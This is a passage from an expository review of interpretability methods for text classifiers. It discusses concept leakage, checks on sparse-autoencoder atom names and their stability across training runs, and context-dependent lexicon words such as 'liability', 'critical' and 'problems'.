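These averages combine the two forms of definition. When a program searches for a pattern, it gives the same answer every time, so kappa is 1 by construction. This helps explain why the screened definitions averaged 0.97 between language models, compared with about 0.20 for the text bottleneck concepts. People can also easily apply a rule like "contains a final game score".

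The reading rules are the harder test, and only five of them had enough human ratings for a comparison on science and technology news. Average agreement was 0.75 among the language models, above the threshold, but only 0.39 among people, compared with 0.45 for the text bottleneck concepts on the same task. Averages over five rules are rough, but the method's advantage on this task seems to come from its surface patterns.

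Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to blind spots that language models share because their training data overlap. If so, the errors aren't independent, and the limit of 8% is too optimistic. For definitions that need judgement, agreement between language models is then at best an upper bound on agreement between people. Automatic scores for atom names may have the same weakness.

Requiring clarity can therefore favour atoms that are close to plain strings, as Dugan and colleagues' stricter threshold did. This is a problem for classes that people recognise from context and tone. On sarcasm, the screened definitions had a balanced accuracy of 0.575, compared with 0.705 for the text bottleneck model and 0.750 for the sparse embedding classifier. On deceptive hotel reviews, the screened definitions reached 0.600, compared with 0.870 for the embedding classifier. A list of 22 single words reached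 0.740 on the same reviews, perhaps because the words reveal where the reviews came from.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks that people can describe with rules. For 1,000 texts, it takes 3 to 10 hours, which is slower than the text bottleneck model, and costs $5 to $15 rather than $1 to $2. Publishing a list of explicit rules also makes a classifier easier to evade by rewording a text.

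### Names that restate the class

A single atom called "is spam" would pass a test of clarity alone, but it is a useless explanation of a spam filter because it only restates the label. The text bottleneck model's "mention of athlete or sports team" nearly does the same for sports news, with a correlation of 0.94 with the class.

Wang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.60 as a sign of restatement. The text bottleneck model had a concept above that threshold in four of the ten tasks, all of them news topics. The highest correlation for a screened definition was 0.59, for "standard bio template" in loan applications. The researchers had switched off the limit on correlation to see whether comparing similar texts and requiring each atom to add something new would be enough without it. Requiring something new would not by itself keep out the first restatement, only later ones that duplicate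 it.

Correlation is an imperfect measure of the problem, because a concept can predict the class very well without restating it. If every spam message in a collection contained a web link and no legitimate message did, "contains a web link" would have a correlation of 1 with spam and still be useful to know.

The measure can also miss restatements that the language model applies badly. In the sarcasm task, the text bottleneck model's concepts included "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", which are practically synonyms for sarcasm. None had a correlation above 0.60, presumably because the language model wasn't good enough at recognising sarcasm. But "mock sincerity" alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.713, slightly higher than all six concepts together.

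Human raters noticed that some definitions the correlation had missed practically give away the answer. Another 38 raters (232 in total) scored every definition from 1 (practically gives the answer) to 5 (independent of the answer). The screened definitions scored higher on all ten tasks, and four of the six sarcasm concepts received the lowest possible rating.

### Information that the name leaves out

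The opposite fault is *leakage*, where an atom's activations carry information that isn't covered by its name. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), this often happens during training because the extra information makes the classifier more accurate.

Suppose a spam filter has an atom called "mentions a prize", with activations from 0 to 1. The activation is 0.02 for a note from a friend and 0.20 for a car insurance advertisement. Neither mentions a prize, but the advertisement is more like messages that do. A classifier that treats anything above 0.10 as spam will flag the advertisement, and the explanation will be that it mentions a prize, which is false.

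Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with an extreme case. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd from even digits using only the two scores. The images for this second task contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even digits, but its scores varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network used that variation.

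Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers would remove the leak in this example, but such answers can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images. A classifier with 20 yes-or-no atoms can learn from combinations of answers that no single atom's name describes.

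High accuracy is weak evidence that the atoms' names are right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the named concepts in image classifiers with random directions and got similar accuracy with the same number of atoms. They also built classifiers for simple coloured shapes, where they knew the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. In one case, they trained the concept scores on the output of an object detector. A classifier that learned its own weights for these scores was right about 100% of the time, but the correct rule applied to the same scores was right only 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The scores contained all the information needed to classify the shapes, but they didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

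In *SENTECON*, Lin and Morency (2023) used a language model to embed the words in 52 categories from the LIWC lexicon. They represented each category by the average of its word embeddings and measured a sentence's activation for the category as its similarity to that average. To check the activations, they had people rate how strongly 100 lines of television dialogue expressed each category, collecting six ratings per line and category (31,200 in total). The activations matched these ratings much better than the lexicon's word counts did.

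The researchers then trained the underlying language model further on each classification task. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.4% on film reviews and from 47.7% to 57.2% on recognising emotions in the dialogue. The category names stayed the same, but for the dialogue, agreement with the human ratings fell below that of the plain word counts. Lin and Morency say the further-trained version adds interpretability "at no cost to performance", but acknowledge that it agrees much less with people. They don't know why the agreement fell. Leakage is a plausible explanation, because the training adjusted the activations to predict the class and did nothing to keep them consistent with the names.

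### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a classifier that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In this account, leakage is benign if the additional information makes up for what the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in a known part of the representation, so that a person can correct that concept without disturbing the rest.

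The main example is a classifier of bird species with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. Its training penalised errors that remained after every named concept was set to its true value. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a classifier restricted to the same 22 concepts, and it recognised the concepts almost as well as the restricted classifier did. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two classifiers shared 4.3 of the 5, about as many as two training runs of the restricted classifier shared.

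This is a good reason to use such a classifier, but a weaker reason to interpret its decisions through the named concepts. The 26 points of extra accuracy come largely from information without a name, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no classifier can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But the restricted classifier's decisions, including the wrong ones, depend only on its 22 concept scores. If those scores measure the concepts they are named after, a reader can see everything the classifier used.

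Correcting concepts is also less safe than the two conditions suggest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when one condition holds exactly and the other very nearly. For example, suppose an unnamed activation indicates when the score for "mentions a prize" is wrong, and the classifier has learned to reverse the score in those cases. If a person corrects the score but leaves the unnamed activation alone, the classifier reverses the corrected score and gets the answer wrong.

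They tested this on bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. The increases were mostly small, but few people would check all 50 concepts, so the error partway through matters most in practice. When the researchers also trained the model with a penalty for any single correction that increased the error, the share of orders with such an increase fell to 51.4%.

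## Scoring learned atoms automatically, with random dictionaries and repeated runs as controls

Human raters can check a few dozen names, but a typical sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of atoms, so researchers use language models both to name the atoms and to test the names. The scores are often around 0.9 out of 1, but the tests detect some kinds of wrong name much better than others, and a dictionary with partly random components can score almost as well.

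### Naming an atom and testing the name

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, named atoms in the usual way. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages in which an atom was most active, and it produced a name such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then received the name and 100 passages, 50 that activated the atom and 50 random ones that didn't, and predicted which passages activated it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

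*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, similar to Dugan and colleagues' check on their descriptions. A model uses an atom's name to predict its activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For 1,550 atoms of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the names in a public database had an average correlation of only 0.43. The researchers also trained Llama to name atoms from their directions, without any passages, and its names scored slightly higher (about 0.45) than the ones it had learned from.

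A name can score well on the yes-or-no test and badly on the correlation test, because predicting whether an atom is active somewhere in a passage is easier than predicting where and how strongly it is active.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a collection has 10,000 messages, and an atom named "mentions a prize" is active in 100 of them. Someone checks every message against the name (the counts are invented):

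| | Mentions a prize | Doesn't mention a prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Atom silent | 105 | 9,795 | 9,900 |

The name's *precision* is the share of active texts that fit it, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Its *recall*, which researchers in this area usually call *sensitivity*, is the share of fitting texts that activate the atom, here 95 out of 200, or 47.5%.

The passages with the highest activations can't show the low recall, since the atom is active in all of them. The yes-or-no test hardly shows it either. Of 50 messages that activate the atom, 95% fit its name. Of the messages that don't activate it, only about 1 in 94 mentions a prize, so a random sample of 50 will usually contain one or none. A model that applied the name perfectly would score about 97%. Even if the atom missed 855 of 950 prize messages, a recall of 10%, the score would still be 93%.

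Low precision produces false reasons, such as "mentions a prize" for the blocked car insurance advertisement. With low recall, the reason may be correct for this message, but the reader will wrongly expect the filter to treat other prize messages the same way.

Recall can be low because the atom's name is too broad, as when an atom named "Tom" is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". It can also be low because the atom itself covers only an arbitrary part of a natural category. One known cause of this is *feature absorption*. If a dictionary has one atom for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity favours using only the algebra atom on a text about algebra, so the mathematics atom is inactive there.

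### Writing new texts that should activate an atom

To measure an atom's recall, researchers need texts that fit it but that they didn't find through its activations. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate an atom, asked for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the ten activated it. They left the atom's name out of the request so that a bad name wouldn't lower the atom's score. When they added automatically generated descriptions of the atom, fewer of the new texts activated it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

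They tested a dictionary of about a million atoms for Gemma 2 2B, the language model that Dugan and colleagues used for their detector of AI-written text. Most of the atoms they examined did well. But of the 1,347 atoms with a naming score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were inactive in at least half of the new texts, and 23 were inactive in at least 80%.

The atoms might have failed to activate because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a well-named atom with passages that did activate it. These texts were mixed with others so that annotators didn't know which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the atom.

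The 6% failure rate applies to a favourable selection of atoms. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 atoms and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. This left out rare atoms and atoms that need a longer context. They also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 atoms and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

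A follow-up looked at TopK autoencoders, which score all atoms for each input and keep only the k highest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o paraphrase texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and measured how often an atom active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, atoms that were active at least half the time nearly always stayed active. Rarer ones, active 0.5% to 5% of the time, often didn't:

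| Atoms in the dictionary | Atoms kept per input (k) | Sensitivity of rarer atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.650 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.585 |

On a larger set of texts that the researchers had kept aside, the sensitivity of the larger dictionary was only 0.467.

Changing the number of atoms in the dictionary alone made almost no difference. Raising k alone from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer atoms from 0.645 to 0.497, even though it improved reconstruction. With a larger k, many atoms have nearly equal scores around the cut-off, so a small change in wording can reorder them. With k at 128, one atom ranked 128th for "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" and 155th for a paraphrase of it. Of the active atoms closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

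This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly with the number of active atoms. But the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. A paraphrase changes the words, so an atom for the word "thorough" should become inactive if the paraphrase has "careful" instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some atoms represent wording like this. They also trained the dictionary on single tokens but computed each text's code from activations averaged over all its tokens, which may have made the codes less reliable.

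The size of the problem also depends on the language model. For a small Qwen model, the same test gave 0.987 for the smaller dictionary and 0.929 for the larger one. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps an atom's rank above the cut-off after paraphrasing. This raised sensitivity on the separate GPT-2 texts from 0.467 to 0.555, but didn't help with a larger Gemma model.

### Recovering atoms from synthetic data

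Sensitivity describes how consistently an atom behaves, but not whether the language model uses anything like it. The true atoms of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data whose true atoms they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 atoms, of which about 20 could be active at a time, so that the settings matched the data.

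They measured the quality of the reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the data)

and the recovery of a true direction by its cosine similarity to the nearest atom (0 if the two are perpendicular).

The four autoencoder types tested differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. TopK allows a fixed number of active atoms per input, BatchTopK allows a fixed total for a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

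When all the true directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common directions occurred in about 1 of 16 data points and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well without containing most of the directions that generated it.

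In this data, each direction is active independently of the others, which is unlikely to be true of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated directions, and TopK again did best. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, so its success may be limited to synthetic data.

### What a partly random dictionary scores

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that limited how much training could change either the encoder or the decoder. The encoder determines when each atom is active, and the decoder contains the atoms' directions.

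A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions fixed while the encoder learns when to use them. A *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but training can turn each one by up to about 37 degrees, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. A *frozen encoder* keeps the random pattern that activates each atom fixed, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the directions. If the usual tests detect meaningful learning, the ordinary autoencoder should easily beat all three.

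The researchers trained the autoencoders, each with 73,728 atoms, on Gemma 2 2B and applied three tests besides reconstruction. The first is the naming test. The second, sparse probing, ranks atoms by the same rule as Kantamneni and colleagues but trains a classifier on only the top atom. The third, causal editing, changes the activations for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still treats its inhabitants as French speakers. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

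The headline results are 0.87 against 0.90 for naming, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, with the partly random dictionary first each time. The table shows how the variants of BatchTopK did, averaged over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
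| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different variants, and no single variant matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. It also reconstructed the activations better every time. So training improves the dictionary, but some of the gaps are surprisingly small.

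The naming test depends on when an atom is active, which the encoder controls. In the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88 with BatchTopK, the encoder is still trained. Its good names show that an atom can have a sensible activation pattern without a well-learned direction. With the frozen encoder, where the activation pattern is random, only about 30% of atoms scored above 0.7.

Soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. An atom could keep 0.8 of its random starting direction, add 0.6 of some meaningful direction, and end up with a similarity of about 0.6 to the meaningful one. That is far more than chance would produce, though it isn't a close match.

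Some of the causal editing results contain little information. On another layer of Gemma and on a Llama model, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would presumably score about 0.5, because it would fail all of one half of the test and pass all of the other.

For text classification, sparse probing is the most relevant test because it builds a one-atom classifier. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates the scores. Among tens of thousands of atoms, some will match a class by chance. Finding an atom in a large dictionary that separates spam from legitimate mail is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the dictionary has isolated a concept. Running the same search on a frozen dictionary would show how well the best atom separates the classes when the dictionary isn't learned.

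Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the difference between its score and theirs on each test.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Whether a gap of 0.03 matters depends on how much the scores vary by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in a widely used benchmark suite five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Chanin then used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The minimum gap was 0.016 for naming and 0.035 for single-atom probing. By this rough standard, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 on naming is probably real, while a difference between 0.69 and 0.72 on a single run of probing could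 be noise.

Two other, related tests in the suite did much worse. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. It then measures how much of the bias setting the gender-associated atoms to zero removes. With some settings, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoder was trained longer, which would mean that the untrained version was better. Chanin recommends against using either test.

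The tests also do not always distinguish reliably between similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar variants three times each, and on several tests a different variant scored best in each repetition. The most reliable test was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Chanin couldn't check the naming score against known atoms, because artificial directions don't correspond to anything in language. Other results suggest that the score doesn't simply track dictionary quality. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained some autoencoders on a random sample of activations and others on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample gave better naming scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

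### Training the same dictionary twice

If an atom is a real component of the language model, it should appear again in a second training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on a small language model, Pythia 160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

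Atoms have no fixed order, so the researchers had to match atoms between the two runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every atom exactly one partner and chooses the pairs to maximize the total cosine similarity. The result can leave out the most similar pair. Suppose atom A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to atoms C and D, and atom B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to them. Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0, whereas pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.6.

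Each atom has a direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so Paulo and Belrose matched the two runs' atoms once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two runs shared only 42% of their atoms. For a dictionary of 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

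The overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, found that more than 90% of atoms were shared.

Shared atoms had better naming scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well, so a good name doesn't guarantee that an atom will reappear in another run. One unshared atom, named roughly "abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases", scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words.

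Good benchmark scores don't guarantee that two dictionaries contain the same atoms. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, but only 2% of the atoms had a close match in it. With 50 million, 29% did.

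### When the atoms match but the codes don't

Even with identical dictionaries, two encoders can describe a text differently. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, (0.8, 0.6) was exactly 0.8 "film" plus 0.6 "dull", but also exactly 0.35 "film" plus 0.75 "dreary". If the dictionary contains all three atoms, one encoder can choose "film" and "dull" and the other "film" and "dreary", and both will reconstruct the embedding perfectly.

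Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has a rival that is just as accurate but activates different atoms on some inputs. They also measured the disagreement. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M with 4,096 atoms, of which 40 were active at a time, and matched the atoms from different runs. The matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.81, but the codes had an overlap of only 0.40, where

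overlap = atoms active in both codes / atoms active in at least one

If both codes have 40 active atoms, this means they share about 23.

Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 shared atoms out of 40, though these are harder to interpret. Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate version, with an encoder that works in several steps, reached almost perfect overlap on one kind of synthetic data but did slightly worse than the standard autoencoder on Pythia. They think the remaining obstacle is the training process, not the design of the encoder.

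Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, tried to certify individual findings in advance. They used small dictionaries and known features, and counted a feature as recovered if an atom was similar enough to it. When they repeated training with three random seeds, 55% of the features were recovered in some runs but not in others. The average similarity between features and their nearest atoms hardly changed, so a summary figure for the whole dictionary would have hidden the instability.

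Tajfar and Tajfar's certificates guarantee that a feature will still count as recovered if the dictionary changes by no more than a certain amount. In a simple version where all atoms have length one, moving an atom by 0.05 changes its similarity to any fixed direction by at most 0.05, so an atom with a similarity of 0.96 to a feature will stay above a threshold of 0.90. The changes between training runs are much larger. Two atoms with a similarity of 0.7, the minimum that Paulo and Belrose count as a match, are √(2 − 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77 apart. The certificates were never wrong in the tests, but they gave no informative guarantee for any feature across runs.

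### Can different dictionaries both be right?

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs produce different accounts of a model's true mechanism, the accounts "surely cannot both be correct". Paulo and Belrose draw the milder conclusion that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of several ways to divide the activations into categories, which could themselves be divided further. On this view, two dictionaries can differ as a map of climate zones differs from a map of countries, without either being wrong.

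This is a good reply when the dictionary is only used to describe what a text contains, since "film, dull" and "film, dreary" are both reasonable summaries of the same review. It is less convincing when the atoms are offered as the reason for a decision. The classifier from the earlier example computes 5x₁ − 5x₂ and gives this review a score of 1.0. With the first code, "film" contributes +4.0 and "dull" −3.0. With the second, "film" contributes +1.75 and "dreary" −0.75. Both add up to 1.0, but "film" contributes a different amount in each, and a different word counts against the review.

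It also matters whether the classifier uses the atoms to make its decisions. In Dugan and colleagues' detector, the atoms are the inputs to the final decision, so retraining the dictionary would produce a different detector, and each detector's explanations would be true of that detector. Kerrigan and colleagues instead added their dictionary to a finished news classifier. A second dictionary could produce different explanations of the same decision, and a user would have no grounds for preferring either.

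The disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks from the matching figures. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Gerasimov and others which found that atoms that change between runs carry little predictive information and cluster in small subspaces that reappear. In that case, the runs would find the same subspace and differ only in how they divide it into atoms, much as a selection program may pick "prize" in one sample and "claim" in the next. A developer could then train the dictionary several times, present single atoms as reasons only if they keep reappearing, and treat the others as groups. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each of their dictionaries, so a few repetitions are feasible.

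## Words whose meaning depends on context

Unlike learned directions, which can change between training runs, word atoms stay the same, and anyone can check whether a document contains a given word. But a reader who sees "liability" in an explanation may assume the everyday meaning when the texts use another. Lexicons have the longest record of this problem, because researchers have applied the same lists to very different kinds of text since the 1960s.

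### Negative words in company reports

Finance researchers have often measured the tone of company documents by counting negative words from the General Inquirer's Harvard dictionary. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) examined how well this word list, made for psychology and sociology, suits business. They counted the list's 2,005 words and their inflected forms in 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 listed companies filed in the United States between 1994 and 2008.

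Words that aren't usually negative in finance produced 73.8% of the hits. "Tax", "costs" and "capital" describe ordinary business, "board" usually refers to the board of directors, and "vice" is usually part of "vice-president". Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up more than a quarter of all hits. Of these, Loughran and McDonald consider only "loss" negative.

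To decide which words were negative, they considered the most likely use of every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports. Their new list has 2,337 negative words, about half of which are also on the Harvard list. The 73.8% figure therefore depends on their judgement of each word, not of each occurrence, so "loss" counts as negative even in a sentence about a loss that didn't happen.

The misclassified word "tax" appears in nearly all reports, so it mostly adds noise. "Mine" and "cancer" are worse because they indicate a company's industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" accounted for over 25% of the words counted as negative. A researcher using the Harvard list could conclude that negative reports predict some outcome when the outcome is just more common among mining companies.

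Loughran and McDonald also sorted the reports into five groups by their proportion of negative words and compared stock returns over the four days starting with the filing date. Returns were lower for reports with more words from the new list, but showed no pattern when the reports were sorted using the Harvard list. Across individual reports, the correlation with returns was very weak, at −0.021 for the new list and −0.004 for the Harvard list. When Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to very common words, the two lists produced similar results, so a few frequent words seem to have caused much of the Harvard list's poor performance.

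### The pager that seemed angry

In 2010, three German psychologists used LIWC to trace Americans' emotions on 11 September 2001 through pager messages that had appeared on WikiLeaks. According to *Sadness, fear, anger*, a Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz press release about the study, the data included 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers. The psychologists reported that anger rose continuously throughout the day.

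*Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* (Pury, 2011) found 16,624 occurrences of LIWC's anger words in the 280,074 messages that contained text. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical requests to reboot a computer, sent to a single pager and marked "CRITICAL". LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word because it can mean "disparaging", but in these messages it meant "urgent".

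The first of these messages went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. about 552 were going out every hour. Other traffic declined from the afternoon on, so these messages made up a growing share of the total. Without them, the correlation between time of day and the number of anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20.

Some of the increase was real. Even without this pager, messages sent after the first attack had about twice as many anger words as earlier ones (0.039 per message against 0.019), but the rate did not rise further during the day. The original researchers, Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011), replied in *Automatic or the people?*. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes them as conceding that the automated messages "did distort our findings for anger", though not those for sadness or anxiety. A textbook section, Bit by Bit's *2.3.9 Dirty*, says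 that removing the messages "completely eliminates the apparent increase", which is too strong because the jump after the first attack remains.

The mistake about "critical" produced a false trend because a machine repeated the word more and more often. The mistake would have mattered much less if the word had been equally common all day. Pury recommends reading samples of each word in context and looking for repeated false hits.

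Technical language still distorts the scores that sentiment lexicons produce. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) applied VADER, a widely used general lexicon with some added rules, to short texts written without emotion words. Words for events in the stories, such as "death" and "withdrawal", affected VADER's scores, as did technical terms such as "error" and "block" in texts meant to be neutral.

### Negation and the word "problems"

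A classifier that learns its weights from the texts doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which words are negative. Its weights can still puzzle a reader who sees the words without their context, because they reflect how people use those words.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained linear classifiers to separate one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each category. The atoms were single words, and every classifier reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews. "Problems" was evidence for a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifiers probably couldn't take the "no" into account, because the researchers had followed the standard practice of removing very common words before training, and the usual lists of such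 words include "no".

Context can change what a word indicates even without negation. In reviews of car products, "fit" was evidence for a negative review, since buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" was evidence for a positive review of car products, where people praised a quick installation, but for a negative review of pet products, where they complained about how soon something broke. The same atom needs a different explanation in each collection.

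Loughran and McDonald allowed for negation only before positive words. They ignored a positive word if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" occurred among the three words before it. This rule is sensible for annual reports, because companies often write that they "did not benefit" from something but rarely describe good news as "not downgraded". It would fail on product reviews, where "no problems" is ordinary praise but "problems" would still count as negative.

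A more general repair is to add phrases to the dictionary. Suppose a collection has equally many positive and negative reviews, and 210 of them contain "problems" once (the counts are invented):

| Atom | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "problems", any use | 120 | 90 |
| "no problems" | 50 | 2 |
| "without any problems" | 20 | 1 |
| "no more problems" | 12 | 1 |
| "never had problems" | 8 | 1 |
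| "problems" outside these phrases | 30 | 85 |

If the dictionary has only the single-word atom "problems", the best guess for any of these 210 reviews is "positive", which is right for 120 of them. If the dictionary also has "no problems", the other uses of "problems" are in 70 positive and 88 negative reviews, so they become evidence for a negative review and the classifier can get 138 right. With all four phrases it can get 175 right, and "problems" on its own means roughly what a reader would expect.

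Wan and colleagues' selection score would favour this repair. The phrase "no problems" scores about 40 points, while the word "problems" scores only about 3 because its uses are so evenly divided.

The drawback is that five atoms now replace one, and most of them are rare. "Never had problems" occurs in nine reviews, eight of them positive, but a dictionary of phrases has so many candidates that some will show a pattern this strong by chance. If 10,000 phrases each occurred in nine reviews and had nothing to do with the class, about 195 of them would still have at least eight of their nine occurrences in positive reviews. A strict selection rule would exclude most of these chance patterns, and probably "never had problems" as well.

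A list of phrases also cannot be complete. Someone may write "not a single problem", or "I was expecting problems, but after a year there have been none", which no short phrase covers.

Qu and colleagues kept the single words and showed phrases next to them. Their program extends a word by up to five words on each side until a language model assigns a probability above 80% that the phrase expresses the sentiment in question. It then displays phrases that are both frequent and different from each other. This doesn't enlarge the dictionary, but the program considers only phrases that the language model already links to the sentiment. If a word got its weight for a reason unrelated to sentiment, as a city name might if it appears mainly in one source, the program can't find that reason.

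### Evidence from words that are absent

Some classes have no words of their own. Suppose the sentences in one class always contain "John" and those in the other never do. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly with

score = −1 + 2 × (activation of "John")

A sentence with "John" scores +1, and highlighting the name fully explains the decision. Any other sentence scores −1, entirely from the constant, and has no word to highlight because the decision depends on "John" being absent. Legitimate mail may be partly like this, since many ordinary messages have little in common except that they don't offer prizes.

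Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested what happens when an explanation method has to highlight something anyway. They used 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed only in a first name, "John" or "James". They trained the language model RoBERTa to tell the classes apart, repeating the training many times with different random seeds. They explained the models' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and assigns each word a share of the responsibility. They measured stability by correlating each model's explanation of a sentence with the average explanation from the other models.

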